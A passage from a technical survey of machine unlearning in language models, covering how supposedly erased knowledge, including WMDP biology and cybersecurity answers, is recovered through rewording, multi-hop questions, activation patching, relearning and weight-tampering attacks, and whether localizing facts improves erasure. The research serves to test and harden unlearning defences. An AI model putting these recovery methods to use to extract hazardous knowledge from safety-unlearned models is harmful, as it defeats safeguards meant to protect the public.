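No rewording helped much with the other seven methods. Fine-tuning and direction ablation both recover knowledge from RMU models, so the removal that the researchers describe as robust is robust only against these prompts. Their result also seems to conflict with the emphasis experiments, which recovered 63 percent of forgotten WMDP answers from RMU models. Much of the difference may be because the emphasis experiments tried many prompts on each question and counted any success.

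In layer-by-layer probes, Hindi filler made the answers readable from ELM's activations, but RMU's activations yielded nothing useful with or without it. However, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that a model can fail every multiple-choice question while its activations still contain the answers. In its experiments, small text decoders trained at each layer recovered content from held-out forget-set material across several unlearning methods.

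### Reaching the fact indirectly

Some prompts ask for a fact indirectly, through other facts. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked unlearned models who wrote *The Shining*, for example, and then who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. The second question takes two steps, or *hops*. Across twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy averaged 20.1 percent with one hop, 27.0 with two and 33.9 with three, although the original model did worse on three-hop questions than on direct ones. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) likewise finds that forgotten knowledge can leak through alternative chains of reasoning, and is sometimes easier to recover that way than with a direct question.

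To explain this, Shah, Huang and colleagues used Patchscopes, a technique that has a model put its own intermediate activations into words. For direct questions, the author's name appeared mostly in the middle layers. For two-hop questions, the book appeared in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. Unlearning might disrupt the direct readout and leave the later one intact, though the researchers call this only a candidate explanation. The activations came from the model before unlearning, so they show which layers each type of question normally uses, but not which of them survive unlearning.

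### Comparing a failing and a succeeding wording

To get a location from a prompt result, an investigator can patch activations between two runs of the unlearned model, one with a wording that fails to recover the knowledge and one with a wording that succeeds. Both sets of activations come from the same model, which avoids the main problem with patching from the original model.

As an invented example, suppose a 32-layer unlearned model fails on "Aino Varjola was born in the town of" but answers "Turku" to "Aino Varjola, birthplace:".

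1. Check that the original model succeeds on both wordings and that a retain-only model fails on both. Use wordings that ask for the same kind of answer, because erasure can be much deeper for some kinds than for others, as Lee and colleagues found.
2. Run a layer sweep at the last token, copying the residual stream from the succeeding run into the failing one, and see where "Turku" returns.
3. Copy states in the opposite direction to see where the failing wording's state makes the model lose the answer.
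4. Repeat step 2 with states from the succeeding wording about another author whom the model still remembers, such as an invented Tomás Braga, born in Porto.

Both prompts begin with Varjola's name so that the activations there are identical in the two runs, since these models process text from left to right. If the model retrieves her birthplace at her name, it does so equally well in both runs, and the difference between them must arise at the words that follow.

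| Layer whose last-token state is replaced | With the state from Varjola's succeeding prompt | With the state from Braga's succeeding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Wrong town | Wrong town |
| 12 | Turku | Turku |
| 24 | Turku | Porto |

At layer 12, even Braga's state restores "Turku". That state can't contain Varjola's birthplace, so it must carry something like a request for a birthplace, which later layers use, with the information at her name, to produce the town. By layer 24, the copied state contains the answer itself. The model therefore retrieves the town somewhere between these layers, and the failing wording has already disrupted the request by layer 12. The failure at layer 4 is ambiguous, as failed patches often are, because the request may not have formed yet or layers 5 to 12 may have disrupted it. Either way, the investigator would look for the block in the lower layers, at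 the positions after the name. The results don't show which weights store the link to Turku, but the investigator could look for them by tracing the fact during the succeeding run, as they would in a model with the blocking direction ablated.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, found the middle row's pattern in models that had never undergone unlearning. They taught a small Pythia model the capitals of invented countries, using only statements of the form "The capital of X is Y." The model completed such statements almost perfectly but never gave the capital after "- Capital of X:". Copying the last token's state from the statement form into the list form raised accuracy from 0 to 96.3 percent, and the reverse copy lowered accuracy on the statements from 99.7 to 2.3 percent. Copying the state at the country's name had no effect, while a last-token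 state from a prompt about a different country worked nearly as well, at 95.1 percent, which shows that the patch had located how the model accesses the facts rather than where it stores them.

Their experiment also shows why step 1 includes the original model. A model can fail on a wording because it never learned to retrieve the fact that way, rather than because of unlearning.

No published study appears to have patched activations between differently worded prompts in an unlearned model. The closest work is the layer-by-layer probing of ELM with and without Hindi filler, which can show where the answer becomes readable but not whether the model uses the information at that layer. A patching study would be more reliable with several pairs of prompts, because the choice of comparison can affect the apparent location of the knowledge. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language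 Models* (2023) found that in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject with a different one produced a much weaker peak in the MLP layers than adding noise to the original subject.

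## Checking whether the location is right

Two probes can give different locations in the same model, as the activation sweep and the weight changes did for LUNAR. The researcher could tell which location of the block was correct because LUNAR edits a known matrix. But nobody knows in advance where a model stores a fact it learned in ordinary training, so an investigator needs another way to check a location.

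### The circularity problem

The simplest check is to repeat the measurement. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), for example, runs its causal localization four times for each model and domain. Repetition shows whether a result is stable, but it doesn't detect bias in the method, which would affect every run in the same way.

An investigator could also compare the location with one from an established attribution method, which scores parts of a model by how much they contribute to an output, but this check is circular. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) explain in *LACUNA* that a match shows the methods agree, but nothing independent shows that either location is correct. They also cite evidence that attribution methods pick largely the same neurons for different memorized passages, which makes those neurons a poor reference for any single passage.

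Editing the location seems like a stronger test, but the developer also has to make comparable edits elsewhere. Suppose that relearning points to layers 5 to 8 for Varjola's birthplace, and that "Turku" disappears when a developer edits those layers. The same edit in layers 20 to 23 might have worked just as well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, note that many localization studies rely on a successful edit at the location as confirmation. Success there doesn't show that the edit had to be in that place, that the place was the best one, or that a stronger localization signal would mean a more successful edit.

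### Editing where causal tracing points

Hase and colleagues made that comparison for causal tracing. The method blurs the subject of a prompt by adding noise to its token vectors, so that the model loses the answer. It then restores the clean activations at one place and measures how much of the answer returns:

tracing effect = p(answer | blurred subject, one place restored) − p(answer | blurred subject).

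In one example, blurring the name "Space Needle" lowers the probability that the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Hase and colleagues restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at a time, took the largest effect over all token positions, and divided it by the total drop in probability, so a score of 1 means full restoration.

They did this for 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time at nine different depths. If p is the probability of the false answer before the edit and p* its probability afterwards, the success of the edit is

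(p* − p) / (1 − p).

Facts were not easier to replace at layers with a larger tracing effect, as they should have been if tracing identified the best place to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

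That last comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks. ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain.

In their other experiments, Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, one of which was to erase a fact by making the right answer less likely. The choice of layer explained less of the variation than before, 58.5 percent on average, but the tracing effect still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The results were nearly the same for facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

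Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. This is plausible because the residual stream is a running total, so an edit at layer 6 could add enough of a false answer to outweigh the true one added at layer 18. But such an override only blocks the true fact, which may still be in the weights. Hase and colleagues measured the edited models' answers and didn't try to recover the old facts. They therefore showed that a developer can change an answer by editing any of many layers, but not that each of these edits can erase the fact.

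### Restricting unlearning to chosen weights

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about unlearning in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* Localized methods update only the parameters that an attribution method ties to the forget set, to try to remove that knowledge without harming the rest. The researchers ran controlled experiments to test whether this restriction makes unlearning effective, weighing forgetting against the loss of general knowledge. They conclude that it does not, and that the locality of an update does not in itself indicate how well it removes knowledge.

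In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) later tested the attribution method under favorable conditions, where they knew the location of each fact. They taught Qwen2.5-7B each invented fact through either LoRA adapters or the model's own weights. Their storage score distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.981. They then used NPO to unlearn each of 36 facts, once through each route, and scored each attempt by the amount of forgetting minus the collateral damage. Unlearning through the route that held the fact scored higher for only 17 of the 36.

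The adapters gave the better result 35 times, so this is less random than it sounds. If half of the facts were stored in each route, as the design suggests, always choosing the adapters would match the storage location about half the time. The adapters worked better for this loss wherever the fact was stored. As in the study by Hase and colleagues, nobody attacked the models afterwards, so the adapters may have been better only at suppressing the facts.

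Qian and colleagues also used a version of TOFU to compare ways of choosing about six million MLP weights to update. With both NPO and SimNPO, a random choice did better than seven of the nine other methods, including the one based on storage. The success of a localized edit is therefore hard to interpret without a random edit of the same size for comparison.

### Targeting the source of a fact

The best evidence that location matters comes from attempts to recover the fact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of location. *Output tracing*, which includes causal tracing, ranks components by their effect on the final answer. *Fact lookup* refers to the MLP layers that add information about a subject to the residual stream, from which later components extract the answer.

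For a dataset of 1,567 athletes, Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers by training linear probes to read each athlete's sport from the activations. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. A probe can't easily do this for the assorted facts in CounterFact, the dataset Hase and colleagues used, because the answers don't fall into a few categories. For CounterFact, Guo and colleagues first identified the components that write the answer directly to the output, then looked for MLPs that affected the answer through those components.

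The two approaches select quite different weights. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching (a fast, gradient-based form of output tracing) selected 60 percent of the MLP weights that extract the answer but only 9 percent of those that look it up.

Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the selected components, training the same number of parameters whether they chose the components by output tracing, by fact lookup or at random. The next table shows the results of making the model unlearn the sport of every basketball player. The researchers tested each player's sport first in the format used for unlearning and then as a four-option multiple-choice question.

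| Components trained | Accuracy, original format | Accuracy, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.613 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.611 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 0.602 |
| Random | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.612 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.606 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.595 |

With attribution patching, unlearning looks perfect in the original format, yet the model still picks the right sport in 77 percent of multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup layers worked much better, but training the whole model came close, with a small loss of general ability. The table is therefore stronger evidence that a bad location hurts unlearning than that a good one is necessary.

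For the relearning test, Guo and colleagues edited the model to change the sports it associated with 16 or 64 individual athletes. As Deeb and Roger had done, they then retrained it on the true facts for half of them and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63 percent of the hidden facts when causal tracing had chosen the components to edit, and about 20 percent when the edit had targeted fact lookup. There were only three sports to choose from, so guessing would be right a third of the time, and 20 percent is no sign of surviving knowledge. But in the full results, models edited at random or without restriction were also "competitive" with the one whose edit targeted fact lookup.

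On other tasks, the choice of location hardly mattered or the test couldn't measure its effect. When the researchers changed the sport of every player in one sport to golf, most locations performed about equally well. Relearning restored full accuracy in every case, because a model that relearns that basketball is the sport of half of the players can infer the same for the rest. On CounterFact, relearning recovered less than 7 percent for every location, though fact lookup still held up best on multiple-choice questions.

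One piece of Guo and colleagues' evidence is partly circular. Probes could still read almost every athlete's original sport in the early layers of the models edited by output tracing, but far fewer in the models edited at the lookup layers. They had chosen the lookup layers because a probe could read the sport there, so editing those layers was likely to affect a similar probe. The multiple-choice and relearning tests don't have this problem.

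### Storing records in known weights

LACUNA avoids the circularity by choosing the storage location before the model is trained on the data. Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the model's weights, leaving out the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer layers. They call each set of weights a *mask*.

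Boglioni and colleagues then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of general text and text about the invented people. Training on general text could change any weight, but training on a passage about someone in group 1 could change only the weights in group 1's mask. Afterwards, they trained adapters in the last two layers to answer questions, using 150 profiles kept out of the unlearning tests.

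General ability changed little. For each of four kinds of detail (email address, birth city, phone number and driver's license number), the experiment used 200 profiles that the model had memorized, half to forget and half to retain. The forget set came from three of the six groups, so its facts entered the model through different weights than the retain set's facts did.

#### Scoring precision

A precise unlearning method should mostly change the weights in the forget masks. To measure this, Boglioni and colleagues gave every weight a score, such as the size of its change during unlearning or how far that change reverses what the weight learned about the profiles. A method's precision is the AUC (also called AUROC) of these scores, which is the chance that a random weight from the forget masks scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. The researchers tried several scores for each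 method and reported the highest AUC.

The researchers tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit changes the MLP output matrices in layers chosen from earlier causal-tracing work. MemFlex updates only the modules where the gradients for forgetting and retaining differ. SimNPO can change the whole model. For comparison, the researchers also tested OracleGrad, which is given the forget masks and runs gradient difference only on the weights in them. The table gives the results for email addresses.

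| Method | 1B: forgotten tokens still predicted | 1B: AUC | 7B: forgotten tokens still predicted | 7B: AUC | 7B: change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 | 37.1% | 0.500 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 | 1.6% | 0.500 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 | 9.8% | 0.512 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 0.915 | 1.6% | 0.911 | −1.5 |

In the 7B model, MemFlex and OracleGrad are indistinguishable by forgetting and by MMLU, but only OracleGrad changed the right weights. Those two measures would have missed the difference. The models' confidence does set them apart: both still predicted the retained details correctly, but OracleGrad gave the right answers a probability of 99.9 percent and MemFlex gave them almost none. (OracleGrad could fall short of 1 because some of its permitted weights didn't move. If the score is the size of the change, an AUC of 0.915 implies that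 about 17 percent of them stayed exactly the same.)

The 0.500 scores need careful interpretation because the masks are scattered at random, so every layer and every large module contains about the same share of the storage weights. Choosing whole layers or modules therefore can't raise a method's score above 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within the components that AlphaEdit and MemFlex had chosen, but the scores were no higher. LACUNA tests whether a method finds individual weights, whereas in a naturally trained model, knowing the right layer might be quite informative.

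Qian and colleagues' comparison on the 7B LACUNA model shows the same limit. Random selection came last of ten methods under SimNPO and second to last under NPO, so choosing the weights helped. But each method chose whole columns of MLP matrices, and every column contains a similar share of the masked weights. The better methods must therefore have had some advantage other than finding more of the weights that store the knowledge.

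#### Leakage after further tuning

Boglioni and colleagues then attacked the unlearned models by repeating the question-answering training on other memorized profiles, from neither the forget set nor the retain set. They counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts. Email addresses leaked from a large share of the profiles after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, from some after SimNPO and from the fewest after OracleGrad. The researchers see this as a sign that precise edits erase knowledge instead of hiding it, as imprecise edits do.

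For phone and driver's license numbers, however, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, despite a precision of at most 0.516. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. SimNPO and OracleGrad leaked largely the same profiles, and exactly the same ones for driver's license numbers. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that some records are hard to unlearn.

The weakness of the attack may explain part of this. The question-answering training changes only the last two layers, so it can repair the readout there but can't undo changes in earlier layers. SimNPO may have left the numbers in place but blocked access to them in those earlier layers. It also lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, and a model with that much damage may leak less regardless of how much it still stores. For email addresses, the attack may instead overstate what remains, because they often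 follow from a person's name and 200 attempts might produce some by guessing. Running the attack on a model that had never seen the forgotten profiles would show how many.

OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in location, but OracleGrad also uses a different loss and changes far fewer weights. The missing control would apply gradient difference to an equal number of random weights outside the forget masks. If the resulting model leaked much more than OracleGrad, location would be the likely reason.

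#### Whether ordinary models store facts this way

Boglioni and colleagues doubt that storage in ordinary models is always so localized, and their own training results give some support for this. With only 1 or 2 percent of the weights available to each group, neither model memorized a usable number of profiles. Even at 5 percent, the models memorized much less than when training could change every weight. Training without masks is not restricted in this way and may spread one fact over many more weights. The researchers suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data should confine it to chosen weights from the start.

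LACUNA therefore shows what a developer could gain from knowing where a confined fact is stored. It provides less evidence about whether an ordinary fact has a location small enough to edit.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how each group measured success. Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit changed the answer, and Qian and colleagues measured forgetting and side effects without an attack. By those criteria, many locations work. Guo and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the facts, and location mattered in some of their tests. One would expect this if a fact can be blocked almost anywhere in the model but can be erased only by changing the place where it is stored.

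Guo and colleagues found that edits based on output tracing often did no better than updating the whole model, which supports Hase and colleagues' doubts about causal tracing. Guo and colleagues disagree only with the broader conclusion that localization is useless for editing.

A recovery attack succeeds when "Turku" returns to the output, so searching for the changes that matter most to its success is a kind of output tracing. The search is likely to favour the block and the last steps of the readout, where editing did worst in the experiments on athletes. To reach the source, an investigator would also have to ask, as Guo and colleagues did on CounterFact, which earlier components supply the information that the recovered readout uses.

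Whether localization helps may also depend on the kind of knowledge. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that localization often failed to beat random selection in other kinds of post-training, although unlearning studies report large benefits. It suggests that unlearning studies mostly target facts that depend on MLPs. For skills that depend on attention, training changes the relevant circuits so much that a location found beforehand soon goes out of date. Locations found for factual knowledge can go out of date too, as they did in the retrained models where place names moved to other neurons.

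A correct location can also be a bad place to edit if the model uses the same weights for knowledge it should keep. According to *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), earlier work had rigorously tested the role of location in controlled settings, but not the role of this overlap. LACUNA partly avoids the question because its forget and retain profiles entered the model through separate weights.

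### Whether agreement between attacks is confirmation

If relearning, steering and patching all point to the same layers, the result seems much more reliable than if only one of them does, though how much more depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two attacks each point to the wrong layers 30 percent of the time. Both are wrong in only 9 percent of cases if their errors are independent, but in 30 percent if they always go wrong together and in the same way, in which case the second attack adds no evidence.

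Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the success of different attacks is related. They used eight methods to unlearn WMDP's biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight checkpoints for each method, which made 65 models with the addition of one publicly released model. They ran eleven attacks on every model, five that changed the prompt and six that changed the activations or weights, and recorded how much each raised accuracy.

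This gives a table with 65 rows and 11 columns. Che and colleagues applied principal component analysis to it, giving more weight to models that had unlearned well and kept their general abilities. Three independent directions explained 89 percent of the variation. If the attacks were unrelated, it would take about eleven, so Che and colleagues infer that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

Similar attacks also tended to cluster. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text behaved much like prompt attacks that don't use gradients. Fine-tuning on biology papers behaved differently from all the other attacks, and its variants differed considerably from one another. Finding the same location with pruning and with fine-tuning on harmless text is therefore weaker evidence than finding it with attacks from different clusters.

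The number three may not be exact, though. The eight checkpoints from each training run resemble each other, so the 65 models amount to far fewer independent cases, and all of them come from one base model. Attacks with large effects also dominate this kind of analysis unless researchers rescale them, and Che and colleagues describe only centring and weighting the data. In the best checkpoint for each method, the strongest prompt attack raised accuracy by 1 to 14 points, while the strongest tampering attack raised it by 8 to 47. Three directions could therefore describe the fine-tuning attacks well but miss much of what distinguishes the prompt attacks.

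The study measured whether attacks succeeded, not where they acted. Two attacks could succeed on the same models in different ways because those models' blocks are generally fragile. They could also act at the same location but differ in strength. The results are a reason not to count eleven successful attacks as eleven confirmations, but we can't tell from them how many confirmations there are.

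Agreement between investigators can mislead even when their probes are sound. If two investigators had each restored only layer 7 of the RMU model, they would have agreed on an incomplete answer, because layers 6 to 8 produce that block together.

### Scoring a recovery attack against known weights

The direct test would be to derive a location from a recovery attack and compare it with LACUNA's masks, but nobody seems to have published this. Boglioni and colleagues scored the changes that unlearning made and used their attack only to count leaks. Qian and colleagues judged their ten selection methods on LACUNA by the final result and didn't compare the chosen weights with the masks.

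An investigator would get a misleading answer by unlearning the email addresses with SimNPO, relearning on other profiles, and checking whether the weights that moved back toward their original values lie in the forget masks. Relearning often retraces the unlearning edit, and SimNPO's edit had a precision of only 0.515, so an attack that reversed it perfectly would score about the same. The low score would mean that the attack had found the block, which is mostly outside the masks.

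A fairer test would score storage and block separately:

1. Unlearn one kind of detail, then fine-tune the model on memorized profiles outside the forget set until forgotten details return. All layers should be free to change.
2. Run the same attack on a model trained without the forgotten profiles, to measure how many details it guesses.
3. Compare the weights that the attack moved with those that unlearning had changed. This shows how well the attack finds the block.
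4. In the recovered model, estimate how much each weight contributes to the returned answers, for example by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Compute the AUC of these estimates against the forget masks. This shows how well the investigator can find the storage.
5. Make the same estimates in the unlearned model before the attack and in the original model.

The last step measures how much the attack helps locate the fact. If the AUC is as high before the attack as after it, the attack didn't help. If the original model gives the highest AUC, a developer who still has that model should trace the fact in it.

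A further check is to compare a location with the masks for all six groups. The location found for the people in group 1 should match group 1's mask better than the other five masks. If it matches all six equally, the method has found weights that hold personal details in general, and editing them would damage the retained profiles.

Patching and steering usually identify layers or directions, so they would need models with a different kind of mask. In preliminary work, Boglioni and colleagues tried masks made of whole attention heads and MLP neurons and found that the models memorized about as well. Whole-layer masks might also be possible. In the 1B model, one layer contains about 7 percent of the weights that masks may use, slightly more than each group had. However, a single layer may not be able to memorize the profiles.

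The investigator could also put the block in a known place, as Deeb and Roger did in their birthday experiment, by allowing unlearning to change only the last two layers. LACUNA's masks leave those layers out, so the storage and the block would be in separate, known places. If a method located the email addresses in the last two layers, it would have found the block instead of the storage.

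## Choosing what to edit from what the attack revealed

A diagnosis helps a developer only if it changes the edit. Quantization led to one remedy, SURE, but it showed only that the edit should be larger. In the LACUNA experiments, OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but the researchers had specified which weights held them. A developer working on an ordinary model has to find those weights by experiment. Several methods try this with a recovery attack, activation patching or, in one early case, a different kind of attack.

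These methods also change the loss, the length of training or the number of weights involved, so each needs a control that applies the same method in a different place.

### An early attempt with adversarial noise

Jung, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Attack and Reset for Unlearning*, worked with classifiers that estimate a person's age group from a photo or recognize attributes such as smiling. They wanted a classifier to forget particular people's photos but remain good at the task. Their attack doesn't try to recover anything. It produces *adversarial noise*, a pattern of tiny pixel changes chosen to increase the classifier's error. The method has four steps:

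1. Compute the adversarial noise for each photo in the forget set.
2. Run the photo and the noise through the classifier separately, and compute the gradients for each convolutional filter (a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image).
3. Reset the half of the filters whose two gradients differ least.
4. Fine-tune the network on the retain set.

The noise traces the outlines of the face and hair, so Jung and colleagues reason that a filter reacting similarly to both inputs has become tuned to that photo. But a filter that hardly reacts to either input would also show a small difference, so the rule may select filters that have little to do with the photo.

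They judged forgetting by how well a simple classifier could tell forgotten photos from photos that the network had never seen. If M is its accuracy, the overall score is

½ · (accuracy on the original task) + ½ · (1 − 2 · |M − 0.5|).

The table gives the average score on two datasets, in percent, for different ways of choosing which half of the filters to reset.

| How the researchers chose the filters | Score |
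|---|---|
| Adversarial noise | 86.1 |
| Largest gradients on the forget set | 85.9 |
| At random | 84.7 |

Resetting half the filters at random already improved on the best earlier method, which scored 83.2. Choosing the filters by their gradients helped a little, adding 1.2 points. The attack added another 0.2, which is well within the variation between runs, so there is hardly any sign that it helped. The researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning could bring the forgotten photos back.

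### Why relearning restores some directions first

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* bases its edit on a recovery attack. The researchers made Llama-3.1-8B forget WMDP's cybersecurity knowledge, relearned it, and compared the MLP activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models. They ranked the principal directions of the original activations on the forget set by variance. If v_k is one of these directions, the share of unlearning's effect that the attack reversed along it is

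recovery = (h_unl − h_rel) · v_k / (h_unl − h_orig) · v_k,

where the three h's are the activations in the unlearned, relearned and original models.

Unlearning had mostly moved the activations along a few high-variance directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of that movement. Unlearning had changed the activations little along low-variance directions, and relearning reversed a smaller share of that change. This held for several unlearning losses, and for both LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning. However, the shares for low-variance directions are probably noisy, because calculating them means dividing by a very small change.

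A single linear layer shows why variance should matter. Suppose the layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and unlearning changed that matrix from W₀ to W₀ + D. Suppose also that the attack pulls the layer's outputs back toward their original values, so that its loss is

½ · average of ‖(W − W₀)x‖².

The gradient at the start of the attack is DΣ, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the attack's texts. If the inputs average zero and v_k is one of their principal directions with variance σ_k², then Σv_k = σ_k²v_k. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the edit's effect on v_k from Dv_k to

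(D − ηDΣ)v_k = (1 − ησ_k²) · Dv_k.

Each step removes the same fraction of what is left, and that fraction is proportional to the variance. After T steps, the recovered share is

1 − (1 − ησ_k²)ᵀ ≈ 1 − exp(−ησ_k²T),

where the superscript T is the number of steps. Reaching 90 percent takes about 2.3 / (ησ_k²) steps. If ησ_k² is 0.1, that is 23 steps. A direction with one hundredth of the variance needs about 2,300, and after 23 steps the attack has recovered only about 2 percent of the edit there. The attack's inputs contain very little of that direction, so they provide very little information about how the layer should handle it.

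The paper states the same formula for activations throughout the network but proves it less rigorously. It shows that gradients are larger along high-variance directions, then asserts the recovery rate without deriving it from the size of the gradients. The linear version also makes favourable assumptions. A real attack trains the model on answers and doesn't have to restore the original weights, and its texts may vary along other directions. Adam, which rescales each weight's step, would probably also reduce the difference in recovery rates. The hundredfold difference is therefore best treated as a rough guide.

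Ordinary unlearning ends up in the directions that are easiest to restore because its own gradients are also largest there. Low-variance directions need larger edits, though. Along a direction with one hundredth of the variance, the inputs are typically a tenth as large, so an edit has to be ten times larger to change the output by the same amount.

### Moving the edit into low-variance directions

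The paper's method, MCU (minor component unlearning), removes the mean direction and the top principal directions from each activation before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss does not depend on the high-variance directions. The main experiments remove 8 or 32 directions in total.

One of the losses it modifies is MLP Breaking, which pushes an MLP's output h to be at right angles to the original output h₀. The loss is (h · h₀) / ‖h₀‖², with negative values counted as zero. Suppose h₀ is (10, 1) and the first number lies along a high-variance direction. The loss starts at 1. Changing h to (0, 1) lowers it to about 0.01, so training can almost eliminate the loss with a change that relearning soon reverses. If MCU removes the first number from both vectors, the same change has no effect on the loss, and training has to change the second number to lower it.

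The researchers also combined MCU with an earlier method called CIR, which filters the most common directions out of the weight updates. They attacked the models with Deeb and Roger's test, retraining on four fifths of the facts and testing on the hidden fifth. The table gives the average percent probability of the right option on the hidden facts after the attack, where guessing would score 25.

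| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, not attacked | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

CIR produced most of the improvement, and MCU did little without it. Adding MCU to CIR lowered the scores by another 3 to 9 points and kept MMLU within 1.3 points of the original. Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model so that its forgetting survives small changes to its weights, was competitive with MCU. Combined with CIR, it did better than MCU on cybersecurity (28.5) but worse on biology (31.4) and dates (36.9).

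To test whether the choice of directions mattered, the researchers hid the same number of other directions from the loss. The scores are again for hidden facts after the attack.

| Directions hidden from the loss | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| None (CIR alone) | 37.2 | 29.7 |
| Highest variance (MCU) | 31.6 | 26.4 |
| The next group by variance | 36.9 | 29.3 |
| Random | 37.6 | 29.7 |

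Only the highest-variance directions made a clear difference, and most localization studies lack this kind of control. However, the hidden fifth contains only about 40 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, and the results were sensitive to details. When the researchers hid two directions instead of eight, or treated the mean direction like any other, the biology score rose to about 36, which is worse than without MCU. The 3-point improvement on biology would therefore mean little alone, but improvements of 5 to 9 points on WMDP with Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B make it more credible.

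When accuracy before the attack was equal, the cybersecurity score after the attack was 32.6 with MCU and 38.9 with CIR alone. MCU needed 208 training steps to reach the shared pre-attack accuracy, compared with 96 for CIR alone. The slower training fits the derivation, since unlearning should also be slower in low-variance directions.

The attack showed which edits wouldn't last, so the researchers moved the edit elsewhere, but it didn't show where the model stores the facts. MCU may leave the facts in place behind a block that takes longer to undo. The researchers argue that it comes closer to erasing them. They suggest that low-variance directions carry details specific to individual examples, so relearning some facts can't rebuild what the model lost about others. The result of a further attack is consistent with this. When the researchers trained the unlearned model to reproduce the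 original model's activations on the facts known to the attacker, it still scored only about 28 percent on the hidden facts in both WMDP domains.

### Filtering the update itself

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), which shares two authors with CIR, developed the idea more thoroughly. It simulated an attack by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set data for 50 steps, then compared the weight changes with the principal directions of the forget set's activations. Of the attack's change within the directions analysed, 34 percent fell in the top 50. For four existing unlearning methods, the share was 33 to 41 percent. Some of this overlap is inevitable, because gradient ascent on the forget set follows the same gradient as relearning it, with the sign reversed.

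Sondej and colleagues argue that the forget and retain sets share these top directions, so editing them causes wider damage and is easy to reverse. Their measurements support this only in part. The ten directions with the highest variance account for 19.3 percent of the variance on the forget set and 4.5 percent on the retain set, a ratio of 4.3. For directions 300 to 400, the ratio is 1.4, so by this measure the top directions are the most specific to the forget set. But each of the top ten also accounts for about twelve times as much retain-set variance as each of directions 300 to 400, so an edit of the same size there should disturb more of the text the model is meant to keep. Whether such an edit is worthwhile depends on the balance between this disturbance and the greater specificity, and direct tests of the method are better evidence than this diagnosis.

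RepSelect computes its edit as follows:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on the forget set for one epoch, so that the model shows the targeted knowledge or behaviour more strongly.
2. With the adapter active, go through the forget set once and add up the gradients that would make the right answers less likely. Then discard the adapter.
3. For each MLP weight matrix, split the summed gradient into rank-one pieces, λᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where λᵢ is the strength of piece i. (This is a singular value decomposition.)
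4. Weaken the strongest 512 pieces, and apply the result to the original weights in a single step.

In step 4, RepSelect multiplies each piece by λ_min/λᵢ twice, once for the layer's inputs and once for its outputs. Here λ_min is the smallest strength among the 512. The new strength is

λᵢ · (λ_min/λᵢ)² = λ_min² / λᵢ.

Strengths of 100, 10 and 1 become 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so what was the strongest part of the update becomes the weakest.

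Training stopped once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text differed from the original model's by a fixed amount. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of each token in the right answer to WMDP biology questions for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attack | Original | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
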